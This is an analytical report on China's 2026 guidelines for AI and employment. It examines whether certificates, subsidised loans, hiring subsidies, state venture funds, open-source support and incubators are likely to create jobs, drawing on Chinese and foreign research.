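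The labour ministry accepts that certificates need more authority. It wants workers to gain 40 million more of them between 2026 and 2030, including 14 million at senior level or above. 人力资源和社会保障部's *每年1000万人次！关于职业技能培训，好消息别错过* (2026) promises a better national question bank and more common exams, to give the certificates that authority and make them easier to use in different places. Common exams would help with a complaint Farquharson found on social media, that employers ignore the certificates. But assessment bodies might make exams easier in order to meet the 40 million target, and employers would then learn less from each certificate.

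Wang Li, who teaches the night-school course in Shanghai, told the Labour Daily that the certificate proves her students have studied, but that their prospects depend on using the skills at work. She expects AI training to become part of ordinary jobs in hotels, tourism, media, manufacturing and offices, as well as being a separate occupation. A hotel receptionist who passed the exam and then used AI to handle bookings would add one to the ministry's 40 million certificates and might do her job better, but the hotel would not have hired anyone.

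## Existing firms: does cheaper AI lead them to hire?

A hotel that gives its receptionist AI tools may attract more guests and need more staff, or it may serve the same guests with fewer people. Tasks 2 and 5 of the guidelines aim for the first result in existing businesses, and task 1 offers some of them special loans.

There is only limited evidence that cheaper AI leads existing firms to hire. Since late 2023, Chinese employers have shifted their job adverts away from the occupations most exposed to language models. Studies of individual firms mostly cover large companies, but task 2 of the guidelines is for small ones.

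### What small firms should get

The General Office wants more public services to help small firms upgrade, and more digital products that are "small, fast, light and accurate". These are cheap tools for particular jobs that a firm can start using quickly and without an IT department. A furniture workshop, for instance, might pay a monthly fee for a program that reads customers' messages and drafts quotations. In the guidelines, the General Office also promises small firms and the self-employed lawful, equal use of data and algorithms, but does not name anyone who must share them.

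Whether the workshop hires depends on what was limiting its output. Suppose its carpenters can make 15 tables a week, but the owner only has time to price 10. If the program lets her price 20, the carpenters can't keep up, and she has a reason to hire another as long as customers want the tables. If she was already pricing every order that came in, the program saves her time but creates no job. If she employs a clerk to write quotations, she may no longer need him.

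AI can also protect jobs that a small firm would otherwise lose. Li and Wang write in their Peking University review that leading firms may use new technology to widen their productivity lead, while firms that fall behind may have to leave the market. A tool that helps the workshop keep its customers would save the carpenters' jobs, even if it created no new ones.

Hiring also depends on what AI suppliers charge. Li and Wang describe a model by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton in which a foreign AI supplier with market power captures the productivity gains through its fees. Firms that adopt AI still need fewer people for some tasks, but they may not be able to cut their prices, so they gain few extra sales. Competition among China's many AI developers makes this less likely, and equal access to data would also help if officials enforced it.

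### Loans for firms that keep or add staff

Task 1 opens the special employment loans to eligible AI-native companies, which build their business around AI from the start, and to "little giants", the official label for smaller companies that specialise in an industrial niche. The General Office set no loan limit, interest rate or hiring target of its own, and companies have to meet the rules of the existing scheme.

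Jiangsu province has a loan for the same purpose, called Sugangdai. In June 2026 the province raised the borrowing limit for a single business to 50 million yuan, the Yangtze Evening Post reported. A borrower needs a stable workforce of only three people, and the province also offers credit to start-ups and one-person companies. Banks lend mainly based on a firm's credit, using employment data from the labour authorities, and aim to pay out within five working days. Firms with an especially good record of keeping staff get a lower interest rate.

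Officials keep a list of suitable borrowers and favour firms that hire many workers, keep them and follow employment rules. This is sensible lending, but it makes the loans' effect on hiring hard to measure. A firm that already planned to hire 20 people looks like an ideal borrower, but if it gets a loan and hires 20, the loan has created no jobs.

A lower interest rate is unlikely to change many hiring decisions by itself. Cutting the rate on a loan of 5 million yuan by one percentage point saves 50,000 yuan a year, which would not cover a worker who costs 80,000. The loan matters more to a firm that could not otherwise borrow. If a data-labelling company wins a large order but must pay 100 people for three months before the client pays, credit lets it accept the work.

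Jiangsu has promised to track whether its loans keep and create jobs. The launch figures measure credit, with ten banks lending 82 million yuan in the first batch. The province could estimate the effect on hiring by comparing borrowers with similar firms that narrowly missed the list, and tracking the number of insured staff at both for a year or two.

A lender should also look beyond layoffs, because checking only whether a borrower has dismissed anyone would miss openings that go to AI instead of people. In Fofanah's simulated market, cheap AI left 12 fewer people in work. A ban on dismissals reduced that loss only to five, because AI still filled openings that people would have filled.

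### Subsidies for equipment and for hiring

Existing firms can get several other kinds of public money, and the largest sums are for investment. The finance ministry's notice on small private firms covers loans for fixed assets, such as machinery, in fields that include AI, industrial robots and food processing. Its notice on service businesses covers restaurants, care homes, tourism and other consumer services. Firms that hire can claim a one-off payment for each eligible young recruit. CCTV reported that firms with few or no layoffs can get back part of their unemployment insurance contributions.

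| Support in 2026 | Main condition | Most a firm can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Interest subsidy, small private firms | A fixed-asset loan in a listed field | 1.5 points on 50 million yuan for two years, or 1.5 million yuan |
| Interest subsidy, service businesses | A loan in a listed service field | 1 point on 10 million yuan for one year, or 100,000 yuan |
| Hiring subsidy | A new recruit from an eligible group | 1,500 yuan per person |
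| Insurance refund | Few or no layoffs | 60% of last year's contributions (30% for large firms) |

The table shows the terms of the interest subsidies at the start of the year. In mid-August the finance ministry, the central bank and the financial regulator widened both subsidies and raised the amounts, according to Shanghai Securities News. Caixin's *China Expands Loan Support for Tech Innovations and Equipment Upgrades* (2026) reported in May that the authorities had extended a separate lending programme for innovation and new equipment to AI and promising small technology firms.

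A factory that borrows 10 million yuan for an automated production line could receive 150,000 yuan a year in interest subsidy. To get as much from the hiring subsidy, it would have to recruit 100 eligible young people. For a firm choosing between a machine and a worker, these subsidies reduce the cost of the machine by much more. But a firm can also add both, especially if it is expanding.

The hiring subsidy at least has a condition that officials can check. In Hangzhou, the employer must sign a labour contract with the recruit and pay at least three months of pension, unemployment and injury insurance (张 and 蒋, 2026, *1500元/人一次性发放 助企扩岗补助申请截至明年1月底*). The recruit must be a graduate of 2026, a graduate of the previous two years who has not found work, or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24. The subsidy can be claimed only once for each recruit.

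The labour ministry paid 500 million yuan in hiring subsidies from January to March 2026, according to 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily. At 1,500 yuan each, that would cover about 333,000 recruits. Most of them would probably have been hired without the subsidy, because it is small relative to wages. A recruit on 5,000 yuan a month costs the employer 60,000 yuan a year in wages, so the subsidy covers 2.5 per cent of the first year's pay.

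### How an AI firm can grow while its industry shrinks

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with 100 workers who make 100 units apiece. One firm adopts AI, and its output per worker rises by half. It cuts its price and doubles its sales, taking some customers from rivals and attracting others who are new to the market. Sales across the industry rise by 5 per cent. Later the other nine firms adopt the same technology, prices fall further, and industry sales end up 20 per cent above where they started.

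| | Industry sales (units) | Workers at the first adopter | Workers at the other nine firms | Total workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| One firm adopts | 105,000 | 133 | 850 | 983 |
| All ten adopt | 120,000 | 80 | 720 | 800 |

After the first firm adopts AI, its workforce grows by 33 per cent and its rivals' shrinks by 6 per cent, and the industry as a whole loses 17 jobs. AI would still appear to create many jobs to a researcher who compared the adopter with its rivals at that point. Once every firm has the technology, the first adopter loses its advantage and employs fewer people than it did at the start.

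The result would be better if customers responded more strongly to lower prices, as the government's case assumes. It would also be better for China, though not for the world, if the rivals that lost customers were abroad. To judge task 2, officials therefore need to know both whether the firms that received help are growing and what happened to those firms' competitors and suppliers.

### What studies of firms have found

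Researchers usually isolate the effect of AI by following firms over several years and comparing changes at those it affected with changes at those it did not. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* applies this method to companies on China's main A-share stock market from 2009 to 2024. Government AI policies had a significant effect on the number of employees at only some of the companies, which is a reason to doubt that support for AI raises employment everywhere. However, the study tests the effect of policies, and a company can benefit from an AI policy without using much AI.

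*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) links more than 200 million Chinese job adverts from 2015 to 2023 with patents and company accounts to measure how AI adoption changes the skills that listed firms and their subsidiaries ask for. Because it studies skills, it doesn't settle whether firms that adopt AI employ more people. Patents are also an imperfect guide to adoption because, as Li and Wang point out, a firm may patent a technology without using it.

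American evidence covers a more recent period but also skews towards large firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares headcounts from 2016 to 2025 at large listed companies with different levels of AI adoption, and finds no large-scale contraction yet. Among technology companies, the most advanced adopters have the most employees. This may be because big technology companies adopt AI more readily, and many of them also expanded during the pandemic for reasons other than AI.

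These studies reveal little about small firms, such as a furniture workshop with 12 employees. Job adverts cover small firms better. Li and Wang describe a dataset of 73 million adverts that 2.54 million firms posted on the recruitment site 51job between 2014 and 2024. But the dataset over-represents young, educated city workers in middle- and high-paying jobs, and covers traditional industries and low-skilled work poorly.

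### What 750 million job adverts show

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent Chinese evidence. It uses 752.6 million job adverts from China's five leading recruitment sites, covering January 2022 to June 2026, and lists 44,479 tasks that employers mention. A language model scored each task from 0 to 1 for how far current models could speed it up or take it over. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the tasks in its adverts. Java developers score about 0.64, accountants 0.49 and food-delivery riders 0.15.

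The researchers compared each occupation's share of adverts on the two largest sites in the last quarter of 2023 with its share in January to April 2026. Across 962 occupations, that share fell on average by about 12 per cent for each extra 0.1 of exposure. At that rate, Java developers would have lost nearly half their share relative to delivery riders. But exposure accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between occupations, so there were many exceptions.

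The pattern holds up well under different ways of counting. It is slightly steeper when Chen and colleagues compare the same months of 2024 and 2026, which rules out seasonal hiring as the cause. It is also slightly steeper when they give every employer equal weight, however many adverts it posts.

Showing that AI caused the shift is harder. Some of the deepest falls were in sales work, which would also suffer in a weak economy. The general move away from exposed work did remain after excluding property, construction and software, whose own slumps are the most obvious alternative explanations. But the exposure score measures what a model could do, and many employers in the data may not have been using AI. The study also tracks shares of job adverts, not hires, so it cannot show whether total employment rose or fell.

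Chen and colleagues also found that the tasks AI does well became rarer in job adverts because employers advertised less for the occupations built around them. The mix of tasks in adverts for a given occupation barely changed on average. This casts doubt on the official hope that workers will keep their jobs and hand the routine parts to a machine. If that were happening widely, adverts for the same occupation would mention fewer of the tasks AI does well.

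This seems to contradict the ShanghaiTech finding that AI mostly reorganised tasks. Part of the difference may be that Chen and colleagues sorted tasks into 697 broad groups, so a programmer's move from writing basic code to designing systems might not show up as a change. Employers may also reorganise work without rewriting their job adverts. Still, anyone who expects human–machine work to protect office jobs should take the finding seriously, because the study covers far more recent hiring than most of the research on the subject.

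In the same data, an accountant's tasks are about as exposed to AI at a small employer as at a large one. If clerks and bookkeepers in small firms have been safer until now, it is probably because their employers lacked the money or skills to adopt AI. Task 2 is meant to remove those obstacles.

### People and machines in factories and on farms

Under Task 5, officials are to steer industry and agriculture towards people and machines working together. In a factory, a robot might lift and weld parts while a worker sets it up, checks the welds and deals with faults. On a farm, software might detect diseased plants in a drone's pictures, and the farmer would decide how to treat them. The General Office does not specify how many people such a system should employ, so a production line with one supervisor and 20 robots could qualify.

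Shen suggests a better test, in which firms judge an upgrade not only by the labour costs it saves but also by whether it improves working conditions, makes jobs more valuable and increases the demand for workers. Few firms have a reason to collect figures on the demand for workers unless a loan or subsidy depends on it.

When workers share a job with AI, who gains depends on which tasks the AI takes over. Li and Wang summarise a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish the expert parts of a job from the supporting ones. For example, an inspector might spend half her day judging welds and half filling in forms. If AI fills in the forms, the job becomes more expert. Pay may rise, but the factory may need fewer inspectors, and fewer people can qualify. If AI judges the welds, more people can do the remaining work, but pay may fall. This could help less educated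 workers get a job, though a worse one than the inspector had.

There is much more evidence on robots in factories than on AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews studies with differing results. In a US study, a new robot typically replaced about two factory workers, but total employment in the area held up because service businesses hired more people. Much of the fall in factory jobs came from fewer young people entering manufacturing, while existing workers mostly stayed. By contrast, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that cheaper robots in Japan increased robot use and employment, because the industries that bought them produced and sold more.

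China's exporters could repeat the Japanese result where they have room to win more customers. Repeating it will be harder in industries that already have more capacity than demand, because a factory that produces more cheaply will mainly push out other Chinese factories, as in the example of the ten firms.

Job adverts for low-paid production workers mention few tasks that language models can do, with an average exposure below 0.2. In the best-paid adverts with the same job title, exposure reaches about 0.48, because the work involves quality records and coordinating production. Language models therefore threaten the jobs that assembly workers, whose current jobs are at risk from robots, might hope to move up to.

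Official targets for factories focus on spreading AI. The January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing sets targets of 500 typical uses, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 1,000 model companies by 2027. It also calls for service providers that understand both AI and a particular industry. These providers could employ people to install and adapt systems for small manufacturers, one of the plan's more plausible sources of new skilled work.

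### Expanding services

In services, the guidelines put more weight on selling new things. They ask officials to move business services up the value chain and to help consumer services become better, more varied and more convenient, with new experiences on offer. The General Office expects this to increase the number of people services can employ. The June employment plan has the same aim and also seeks to keep employment stable in labour-intensive industries.

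The best argument for this is that richer households tend to spend more on services, many of which need a lot of labour. Service jobs also offset the local job losses in the robot study. In the United States, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that youth employment held up in health care and other in-person services but fell in occupations more exposed to AI.

Chinese job adverts have moved in the same direction. Between late 2023 and April 2026, employers asked for more on-site work and more manual skill. But these figures are also shares, so they can rise without any new jobs. If employers post 100 adverts for office work and 100 for care work one year, and office adverts fall to 80 the next, care work rises from 50 to 56 per cent of adverts even though the number of care adverts has not changed.

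This evidence suggests that in-person services are a good refuge from AI, but it does not show that adopting AI makes a care home or restaurant hire. A care home that uses AI for rotas and records may improve care by giving its staff more time with residents. It will need more carers only if it takes in more residents, which depends on whether they or their families can pay.

The government is also trying to support demand. The service businesses eligible for subsidised loans now include retail and some digital services, as well as care, tourism and sport. The August changes raised the cap on the interest subsidy a person can receive through one lender from 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a year. That makes borrowing cheaper, but people who fear losing their jobs to AI may not want to borrow.

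This is why Cai Fang wants to build up services and social security together. Workers may also have to move to the cities where service jobs are growing. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai calls for changes to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home district.

### Younger and less educated workers

Firms can avoid dismissals and still make it much harder for young people to start work. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after the release of ChatGPT, according to research summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Some economists reply that any general slowdown in hiring hits newcomers hardest, so part of the fall may not be due to AI.

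A comparison between firms in the same national economy weakens the slowdown as an explanation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who used résumés and job adverts from American companies between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, the companies that adopted generative AI sharply reduced their hiring of junior staff, though they may differ from other firms in ways the data do not capture.

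Unemployment can be a poor warning sign here. *Advancing AI Capabilities* found that young Americans were losing ground in clerical and customer-facing jobs, but unemployment among young workers in those occupations had not risen. Firms seem to have hired fewer newcomers instead of dismissing people, and someone who never gets a first job as a clerk does not count as an unemployed clerk.

Less educated workers have different prospects. Manual and in-person jobs are less exposed to language models, and about a third of the Chinese adverts have no education requirement. But Chen and colleagues found that employers increasingly asked for licences and certificates. For accountants, employers ask for at least one certificate in 28 per cent of adverts paying under 5,000 yuan a month, compared with 52 per cent of those paying 12,000 to 20,000. A displaced bookkeeper without qualifications may be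 unable to get the jobs that still involve the tasks she knows.

### AI agents and the plan for software jobs

Much of this research is about older technology. The data in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* end in 2023, and most robot studies cover machines that repeat set movements. In 2026, an AI agent can find a fault in a program, rewrite the code and test it.

Li and Wang describe a model by Menaka Hampole and colleagues in which a worker who loses one or two tasks to AI can spend more time on the others, so her employer may still need her full time. She has less other work to move to if AI can do part of every task. Agents affect more of the tasks in a job than earlier tools did, so results from before 2024 probably understate the risk to office workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities* supports this view. It updates its measure of exposure as the technology moves from chatbots to agents,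 and finds that the fall in young people's employment is largest in the most recent periods.

Agents could also increase the gains that let firms expand. Software is a good place to find out which effect is stronger. Zhu Min of a state electronics research institute said in September that AI programming is the most mature use of AI in the industry, and that the tools are moving from completing programmers' lines of code to working as agents.

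Zhu was speaking at the launch of the industry ministry's plan for AI in software on 11 September, six weeks before the guidelines came out. The plan calls for "employment-friendly" development of the industry, Yicai reported. Lü Weifeng of the China Software Industry Association said the plan would encourage companies to create new kinds of posts and help staff move into higher-value work. The ministry also wants universities and companies to run courses together for the new jobs. Lü said that more employment depends on new products and services.

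The software industry's past growth gives a rough idea of how many new products it would need to keep its present workers employed. Software revenue grew by an average of 15.1 per cent a year from 2012 to 2025, when it reached 15.48 trillion yuan. At that rate, it would grow by about another 52 per cent in three years. If prices stayed the same, the industry could keep all its workers unless output per worker rose by more than that. If agents doubled output per worker, the industry would need about 24 per cent fewer people. Falling prices would make the loss smaller, because the same revenue would then represent more software.

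Progress towards the ministry's 2028 targets will show how quickly the tools spread. Yicai's summary of the plan lists AI programming tools in use across 20,000 larger software companies, 100 upgrading projects, 100 exemplary uses of agent software and at least five good open-source projects, but no target for jobs. A company that used agents to finish the same projects with half its programmers would still count towards the 20,000.

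## Start-ups: do funds, open source and incubators produce employment?

A programmer who loses her job to AI agents can use the same agents to start a business. Under task 3 of the guidelines, two national investment funds, open-source projects and incubators, which give young companies space and advice, should help founders like her. Task 12 extends start-up support to people who have lost work to AI. Task 2 adds a programme, built on open-source technology, to support AI start-ups among small and medium-sized firms, but the General Office gave it no budget or list of benefits.

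Funds, open source and incubators will probably produce more AI companies. They are less likely to produce many jobs, because the national funds back a fairly small number of technical companies, and the businesses that AI has made cheapest to start need the fewest staff.

### The two national funds

The planning agency and the finance ministry launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund on 26 December 2025. A guidance fund invests public money in young companies alongside other investors, hoping to draw private money to the same fields. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has a narrower focus. It dates from January 2025, and its capital comes from a state-run fund manager and China's third national semiconductor fund, 环球网 reported.

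| | Guidance fund | AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Public capital | 100 billion yuan | 60.06 billion yuan |
| Hoped-for total with other investors | 1 trillion yuan | None announced |
| Fields | Chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain–computer interfaces, aerospace, AI and others | Computing power, data, algorithms, AI applications and robots |
| How it invests | Mostly through smaller funds | Buys shares in companies |

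Benzinga, citing the South China Morning Post, reported the AI fund's fields. The guidance fund targets much smaller companies. It gives priority to those worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan in any one of them, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025).

The fund also has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes (Zhu, 2025, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*). That suits a chip designer that may need years to make a first sale. Guo Fangming of the finance ministry said officials would judge the fund on policy results and compliance, without fixating on the profit from one project or one year. But the features of the fund that Guo listed all concern financing innovation, not jobs.

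### From the treasury to a start-up

The guidance fund has three tiers, so public money passes through several intermediaries before a founder can spend it. The amounts in steps 3 and 4 are invented.

1. The central government pays 100 billion yuan into a national fund company.
2. That company invests in three regional funds, where local governments, state-owned enterprises and financial institutions can add money. The Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei fund registered 29.6 billion yuan, the Yangtze River Delta fund 47.1 billion and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao fund 45.05 billion, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025).
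3. A regional fund puts 200 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion. Other investors supply the rest, and a professional manager runs it.
4. The manager pays 20 million yuan for a tenth of a robot start-up.
5. The start-up spends the money on engineers, computing and equipment. It owes no interest.
6. Years later the manager sells the stake, perhaps when the company joins the stock market, and the investors share the proceeds. If the company fails, they lose their money.

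Each region's fund should eventually exceed 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Ouyang's *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025) reports that sub-funds must put at least 70 per cent of their capital into seed- and early-stage companies, that their average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan, and that a regional fund may never be the largest investor in one.

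These limits allow a rough estimate of how many jobs the fund could create. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. If 600 of them reached 1 billion yuan each and put 70 per cent into young companies, at 50 million yuan per investment, they would make 8,400 investments. If every company then hired 30 people, that would be 252,000 jobs over ten years, or about 25,000 a year, compared with a national target of 12 million new urban jobs. The total could be higher, because smaller investments would reach more companies and successful companies would keep hiring. But AI is only one of the fund's fields, and some of these companies would have found money elsewhere.

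The fund is also young. At the launch, the regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies. By March 2026 the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei fund had made its first payments, to four sub-funds and one company (GMT8 Press, *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch*, 2026). On 3 November Ren Zhongbao, an official at the planning agency, was still describing the plan to focus on seed and early-stage companies, Cailian Press reported. Ren also promised more loan guarantees and special insurance for technology firms.

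All three regions are on or near the coast. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reported that managers do not have to invest a set share in any one place, so a sub-fund in Shanghai could back a company in Guiyang. But venture investors tend to choose companies they can visit easily, so this fund will probably do little for the inland provinces that task 1 is supposed to help.

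### What the AI fund has bought

Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said on 19 October that the AI fund had invested in a batch of good projects (财新网, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026). Zhantou Guancha, a Chinese newsletter on strategic investment, pointed out that Wei did not name the companies or give the amounts invested.

Company registers give a few details of the fund's investments. In July the fund became a shareholder in Aijie Kexin, a Beijing chip designer founded in August 2023, National Business Daily reported. The company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million yuan to 5.41 million, so the new shares made up about 2 per cent of the total. In November the fund and other investors bought shares in Shiyuan Technology in Shenzhen, and company records imply that the new shares made up about 15 per cent of the total. Registered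 capital shows how ownership is divided, not how much new investors paid, so the fund may have spent far more than these figures suggest.

Other state investors have made much larger investments. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government. The Information reported in June that the company had closed a funding round of more than 7 billion dollars. Funds from Beijing and Shanghai invested in Moonshot, another model developer, alongside the telecoms company China Mobile. The Beijing researcher Wang Peng told China Daily that such deals aim for technological self-sufficiency as well as profit.

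That may be a good reason to make them, but it has little to do with employment. DeepSeek was seeking more than 50 billion yuan, enough for 1,000 investments at the guidance fund's upper limit. A thousand small companies would spend more of that sum on people than a model developer, which spends much of its money on chips, though many of the small companies would fail.

### Do state investors help companies grow?

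China has run funds like these for two decades. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 of them by early 2020, with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) found that only 26 per cent of funds had reached their target size by 2021, and that shortfalls were worse inland. The new fund's trillion yuan is therefore best treated as a target it may not reach.

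Local officials have also used funds to lure companies from each other. If a robot maker moves from Hefei to Wuhan because a Wuhan fund will invest in it, Wuhan can announce new jobs, but Hefei has lost them. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued rules against this practice and other problems, including overly cautious managers and officials who interfere in investment decisions. Later trial rules warn against funds that copy each other or crowd out private investors.

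In the most encouraging research, which concerns AI directly, the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared government and private venture funds in China. Government funds chose AI companies with weaker records, but those companies later grew faster than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often invested in them after the state did. This suggests that officials can find promising companies that the market has missed. However, the economists measured growth mainly by software output, and a company with good AI tools can write much more software without hiring anyone.

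Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu found that the average private fund manager in China disliked investors with government ties, mainly for fear of political interference, and that the most successful managers disliked them most. The researchers asked Chinese fund managers and investors to rate invented profiles of possible partners, and promised to introduce them to real partners who matched their choices. They varied the profiles at random to isolate the effect of government ties. If managers still feel this way, the best ones will be the hardest to recruit for the 600 sub-funds.

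Cheng Conghui and Guo Junhua, who reviewed foreign research on these funds in 2019, treat the growth of start-ups as a separate question from the growth of the venture capital market. The distinction matters because a fund can attract a lot of private money without the companies it backs hiring more people. Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu tested how government venture capital affected the sales and employee numbers of young European technology firms. They found that it had a negligible effect by itself. Joint investments by government and private funds raised sales, but only when the private fund led.

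The Chinese rule that keeps a regional fund from being the largest investor in a sub-fund fits that result well, as long as the largest investor is private. If the largest investor is a city government or a state-owned bank, the state is still in charge.

Officials often report instead how much other money each public yuan attracts. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) gives an "amplification factor" of about 5.8 for six AI sub-funds, which were considering 44 possible projects. A high factor is good news only if the private investors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something less useful. If they were already considering the same projects, the public money has mostly made their investment safer.

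### How open source lowers the cost of starting

Suppose a founder wants to sell landlords a program that answers tenants' questions. A few years ago she would have needed a team to collect data and train a language model. Now she can download an open model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers set during training). She can then connect it to a landlord's documents and start looking for customers.

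She can also pay a developer to run the model for her. 张 and 陈 (2026) write in *人工智能行业专题（16）*, a brokerage report, that Chinese developers are willing to charge close to cost to win market share. These low prices help start-ups, but they may not last once the developers' shareholders want a profit.

Founders who download a model's weights for free still have to pay for computing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a founder would need 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Demand for K3 was so heavy that Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions within days. Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng, engineers at a state institute for the industrial internet, used the episode to argue that publishing weights does not create a complete open-source ecosystem, and that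 China also lacks enough advanced chips and flexible computing capacity.

Under task 3, the government should build "high-level" open-source communities, where developers share models, tools and data, and back good projects. Task 15 encourages companies to put more into such communities and into AI that serves the public. The State Council's AI Plus initiative had already called for universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' assessments, which would give students a reason to improve shared tools that start-ups depend on.

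Public money for free tools makes sense because a firm that improves one gets only a small part of the benefit. The effect on jobs is harder to predict. If the founder can build her program for landlords in a month, so can 50 other people, and they will all compete on price. Landlords will gain, and tenants may get quicker answers, but most of these businesses will earn too little to hire.

### Four starting points for a business

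Task 3 lists four models of entrepreneurship, which differ in where the business idea comes from. Some semi-finalists in Shenzhen's 2026 start-up contest, listed by the city's science and technology innovation bureau, fit three of these models, though the bureau did not sort them by model.

The Yanyuan Fund, a Peking University investment fund in Shanghai, made its first investment in intelligent robots and looks for projects based on research results from universities and institutes. The founders of such projects usually have a working technology and need customers.

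A start-up based on industrial development begins with something an existing industry lacks. Qiwu Technology (启物科技) entered the contest with a general-purpose farm robot. Farms in many places are short of young workers, so the robot may fill gaps without displacing anyone, and people would have to sell and repair it.

The closest entry for vocational skills is Yiqi Robotics (易启机器人), which is building a model of the human body for massage robots. The company needs a skilled masseur's knowledge of how hard to press and where. The General Office presumably had in mind people who use a trade to set up their own business, but a start-up like Yiqi can also turn a trade into software, which could leave less work for other masseurs.

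The fourth model starts from everyday needs. A team at Guangming Laboratory in Shenzhen entered a device that offers emotional companionship. The device creates new demand if lonely people buy it in addition to seeing their families and carers, but it reduces demand for carers if a care home buys it to employ fewer of them.

All three contest entries were in the team category, which is for projects that have not yet become established companies. Most such projects will not employ many people for years, if ever.

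### What founders can claim

The General Office promised AI founders incubation and the start-up support that already exists. The main national benefits date from 2021 to 2023.

| Benefit | Who can get it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed start-up loan | Graduates, unemployed people, returning migrants and other listed groups; small firms that hire enough of them | Up to 300,000 yuan for a person or 4 million for a firm |
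| Tax relief | New graduates, long-term registered unemployed people and some others who register as sole traders | 20,000 yuan a year for three years, or slightly more in some provinces |
| One-off grant | Recent graduates and people who struggle to find work, usually after a year in business | Set locally |
| Free workspace | Graduates | About 30 per cent of the space in incubators built with public money |

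Of these, only the larger loan depends on hiring. The tax relief covers sole traders but not people who register a company, so an AI founder who incorporates to sell shares to investors loses a benefit worth up to 60,000 yuan.

An incubator adds services that a founder would find hard to arrange alone. Mosu Space (模速空间) in Shanghai's Xuhui district has attracted more than 150 companies working on large AI models. Sixteen suppliers offer them computing power through a shared "supermarket", which includes a starter package for new firms. Investment funds are also nearby. Another Shanghai incubator, Moli Community, has brought together nearly 200 companies and held 64 events to match them with customers and partners.

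Those introductions may help start-ups more than the desks do. A start-up with a good inspection program but no customers can employ its founders only until their savings run out. If it finds a factory willing to test the program, it may need to hire installers. The number of tenants is a poor measure of this hiring, because a company that moves to Mosu Space from another office in Shanghai adds a tenant without adding jobs to the city.

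### One-person companies

The General Office did not mention one-person companies, but local governments are keen to attract them. Suzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai's Lingang area all offer them help such as cheap or free desks and computing vouchers. Legally, a one-person company has a single shareholder and can employ any number of people, but the local programmes are for founders who use AI in place of staff.

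Free computing and space can determine whether such a business looks viable. Suppose a founder takes in 8,000 yuan a month and pays 3,000 for AI models and 2,000 for a desk. She keeps 3,000, about what a data labeller earns inland. If the city covers both costs for a year, she keeps 8,000 and has time to find more customers. If she hasn't found them when the support ends, she will probably close the business.

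The education consultancy MyCOS found that more than half of the 2018 graduates who started a business soon after university had given it up within three years. AI may improve a new business's odds of survival by reducing what founders have to spend before their first sale, but it may also worsen them by letting in many more competitors.

Supporters reasonably argue that these businesses are worth helping even if they never hire. The founder has work, perhaps after months of looking for a job, and a failed attempt costs much less than it once did. There is some evidence from Germany, where Marco Caliendo and Steffen Künn compared unemployed people who had received start-up subsidies with other unemployed people. Nearly five years later, more than 80 per cent of the subsidised founders were in work, either still running a business or employed by someone else, and they had done much better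 than the comparison group. The benefit was greatest for those who would otherwise have struggled to find a job.

Most of those Germans started ordinary businesses before AI, in a country with a different safety net, so the figure doesn't predict what would happen in China. But it suggests that a start-up can be a way back into employment, and that officials should track founders as well as their companies.

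The argument that start-ups will hire later is weaker, because the AI tools that replace a founder's first team can also handle extra orders. Buying more computing is quicker than recruiting, and the founder can cancel it the next month without severance pay. She is likely to hire only for work that AI does badly, such as visiting customers or repairing equipment.

Registration figures only show how many businesses existed at the start of a programme. Suppose a city helps 10,000 founders register businesses. If half are still in business after three years, and one in ten of those has hired three people, the programme has produced work for 5,000 founders and 1,500 employees, a gain of 6,500 jobs. If 2,000 of the surviving founders left jobs that their employers never refilled, the net gain is 4,500.

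Employment depends more on what kinds of businesses people start than on how many people register one. A founder who uses AI to design furniture needs a workshop to make it, so her sales provide work for carpenters even if her company employs none. A founder who sells a translation app needs very few workers and may take work from translators. Local officials could favour the first kind of business without guessing which founders will succeed.

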